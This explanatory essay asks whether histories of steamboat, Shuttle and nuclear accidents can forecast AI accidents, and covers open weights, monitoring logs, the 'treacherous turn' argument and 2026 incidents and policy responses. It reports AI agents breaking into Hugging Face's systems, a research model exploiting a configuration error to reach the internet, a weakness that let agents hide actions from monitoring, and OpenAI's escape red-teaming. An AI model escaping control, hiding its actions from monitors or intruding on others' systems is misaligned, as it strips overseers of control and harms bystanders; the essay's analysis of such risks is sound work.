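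Businesses can also protect themselves by using more than one supplier. Trout and colleagues say most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another company ready. This helps when a model stops working, but less when it keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

AI companies can log everything their systems do, including near misses, so they have much more to learn from than crash investigators do. But the logs may be incomplete. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

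### Some models cannot be recalled

A company can withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. On 12 June 2026, access to two Anthropic models stopped because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

Nobody can do the same with a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are free to download. The developer can publish a safer version, but every old copy still works and, unlike a dangerous old car, won't wear out. Users can also try to remove the safeguards from their copies.

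Developers can reduce this risk by offering a model through their own service for several months before they publish the weights. That gives them time to find common faults, but people may still discover a harmful use after the weights are public.

### A "use" of AI keeps changing

Incident rates are hard to compare over time if each use becomes more dangerous. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase each year. If the risk per hour of work stayed the same and users always assigned the longest task an agent could complete, the risk per task would also rise eightfold a year. Most users assign shorter tasks, so the actual rise would be smaller.

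New abilities can also create dangers that earlier safety records don't include. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The safety record of models that couldn't do this is poor evidence about the damage Mythos Preview might cause.

Older technologies also changed. For example, the average steamboat explosion became deadlier around 1850. Analysts can account for some of the change in AI by calculating separate accident rates for different tasks, such as answering questions and running programs. But a task that no earlier model could do has no past rate.

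### Failures that allow no second attempt

Every learning curve in these histories depends on people surviving accidents and changing what they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this will not work for the most powerful AI. Once a system could kill everyone, developers have to control it on the "first critical try", because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) extend this argument to any existential catastrophe, which they define as one from which humanity could never fully recover, so people cannot use it to improve their safeguards.

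The historical record can't test this argument. No technology has wiped out humanity, but if one had, nobody would be here to record it.

One reply is that developers can practise on weaker systems, whose failures do limited damage. Yudkowsky answers that methods which control a weak system may fail on a powerful one. Grey and Segerie describe one way this could happen, a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training but pursues different aims once it is capable enough. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such catastrophic failures speculative. They also argue that a system needs power as well as intelligence to do this much harm, and that people can limit its power.

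The disagreement over whether these histories can forecast AI accidents is largely about whether weak and powerful AI systems will fail in similar ways. If they do, today's incidents are useful warnings, as the scorched seals on early Shuttle flights could have been before the Challenger accident. If they don't, a learning curve could accurately forecast ordinary AI accidents and still be useless for forecasting one caused by a powerful system.

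### Do developers have enough reason to prevent accidents?

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argues that an unsafe technology is unlikely to make the world much worse if its failures mostly hurt its users. If flying were too dangerous to be worthwhile, people would stop flying. Failures that mostly hurt non-users can do more damage, but he expects developers to fix many of those too, because people have less reason to make or use a less safe product. He worries more about technologies that do harm even when they work properly.

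Pedestrian deaths on American roads rose much faster than deaths inside vehicles between 2014 and 2024, which supports his distinction between users and bystanders. Competition can also outweigh the incentive to be safe. During the Cold War, American leaders kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air despite the risk of accidents because they wanted the weapons ready for use. One bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968 without a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, bore much of the risk but could not make the flights safer.

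Garfinkel accepts that weapons are a difficult case, because they can be extremely valuable to their owners while mostly endangering others. Some AI accidents are similar. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, that company may never have used the agent or agreed to the risk.

The computer scientist Lee Pike thinks AI has not yet had an equivalent of the Challenger disaster, a failure so public that it forces developers to rethink safety. He suggests it might involve a medical device, as with the Therac-25, or a failure that spreads through a power grid or air traffic control. A series of smaller failures could also provoke enough anger to change the rules. Pike wants governments to act before then, partly because he fears an overreaction. After Three Mile Island, he notes, American regulators did not approve construction of a new nuclear plant until 2012.

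The Shuttle's history is also a reason not to rely on a disaster to fix the problem. NASA stopped flights for more than two years after Challenger, but it later accepted known damage again and lost Columbia.

### How quickly did people respond in 2026?

Two incidents at OpenAI give a first idea of how long it takes to respond to an AI failure. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

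| Response | Date in 2026 | Time since the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models | 23 July | less than a month |
| Senate draft with a power to block unsafe models | 14 September | 2 months |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September | 2 months |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | October | 3 months |
| New federal law on catastrophic AI risks | none by 1 December | more than 4 months |

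OpenAI acted faster than Congress. Its September pause in training was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause lasted only 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training.

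A short pause could mean that software is quick to repair or that the company did not look hard enough. The first pause did not remove every weakness, since a model got out again in September. METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

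Politicians introduced new proposals quickly, though not all were reactions to the July incident. A bill to require twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies came out on 4 June (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The House "kill switch" bill did follow the incident (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

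Under Anthropic's draft federal AI safety law, the government could block a model only to prevent foreseeable, imminent harm that meets the threshold in California's law (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), according to Baker Botts. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree. Outside evaluators who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer.

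Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors was still rewriting it at the end of November. More than two dozen House members had also formed a group that plans to assess the causes of AI failures soon after they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

Four months without a law is not slow by historical standards. In the earlier cases, the median time from a disaster to the main response was two years. If Congress takes that long, it will pass a law in mid-2028. If AI use grows 50% a year, it will by then be more than twice what it was in July 2026. But the July incident caused no known deaths, so it may be closer to the warnings that came before those disasters. The median time from a warning to the main response was seven years, which would mean a law in 2033.
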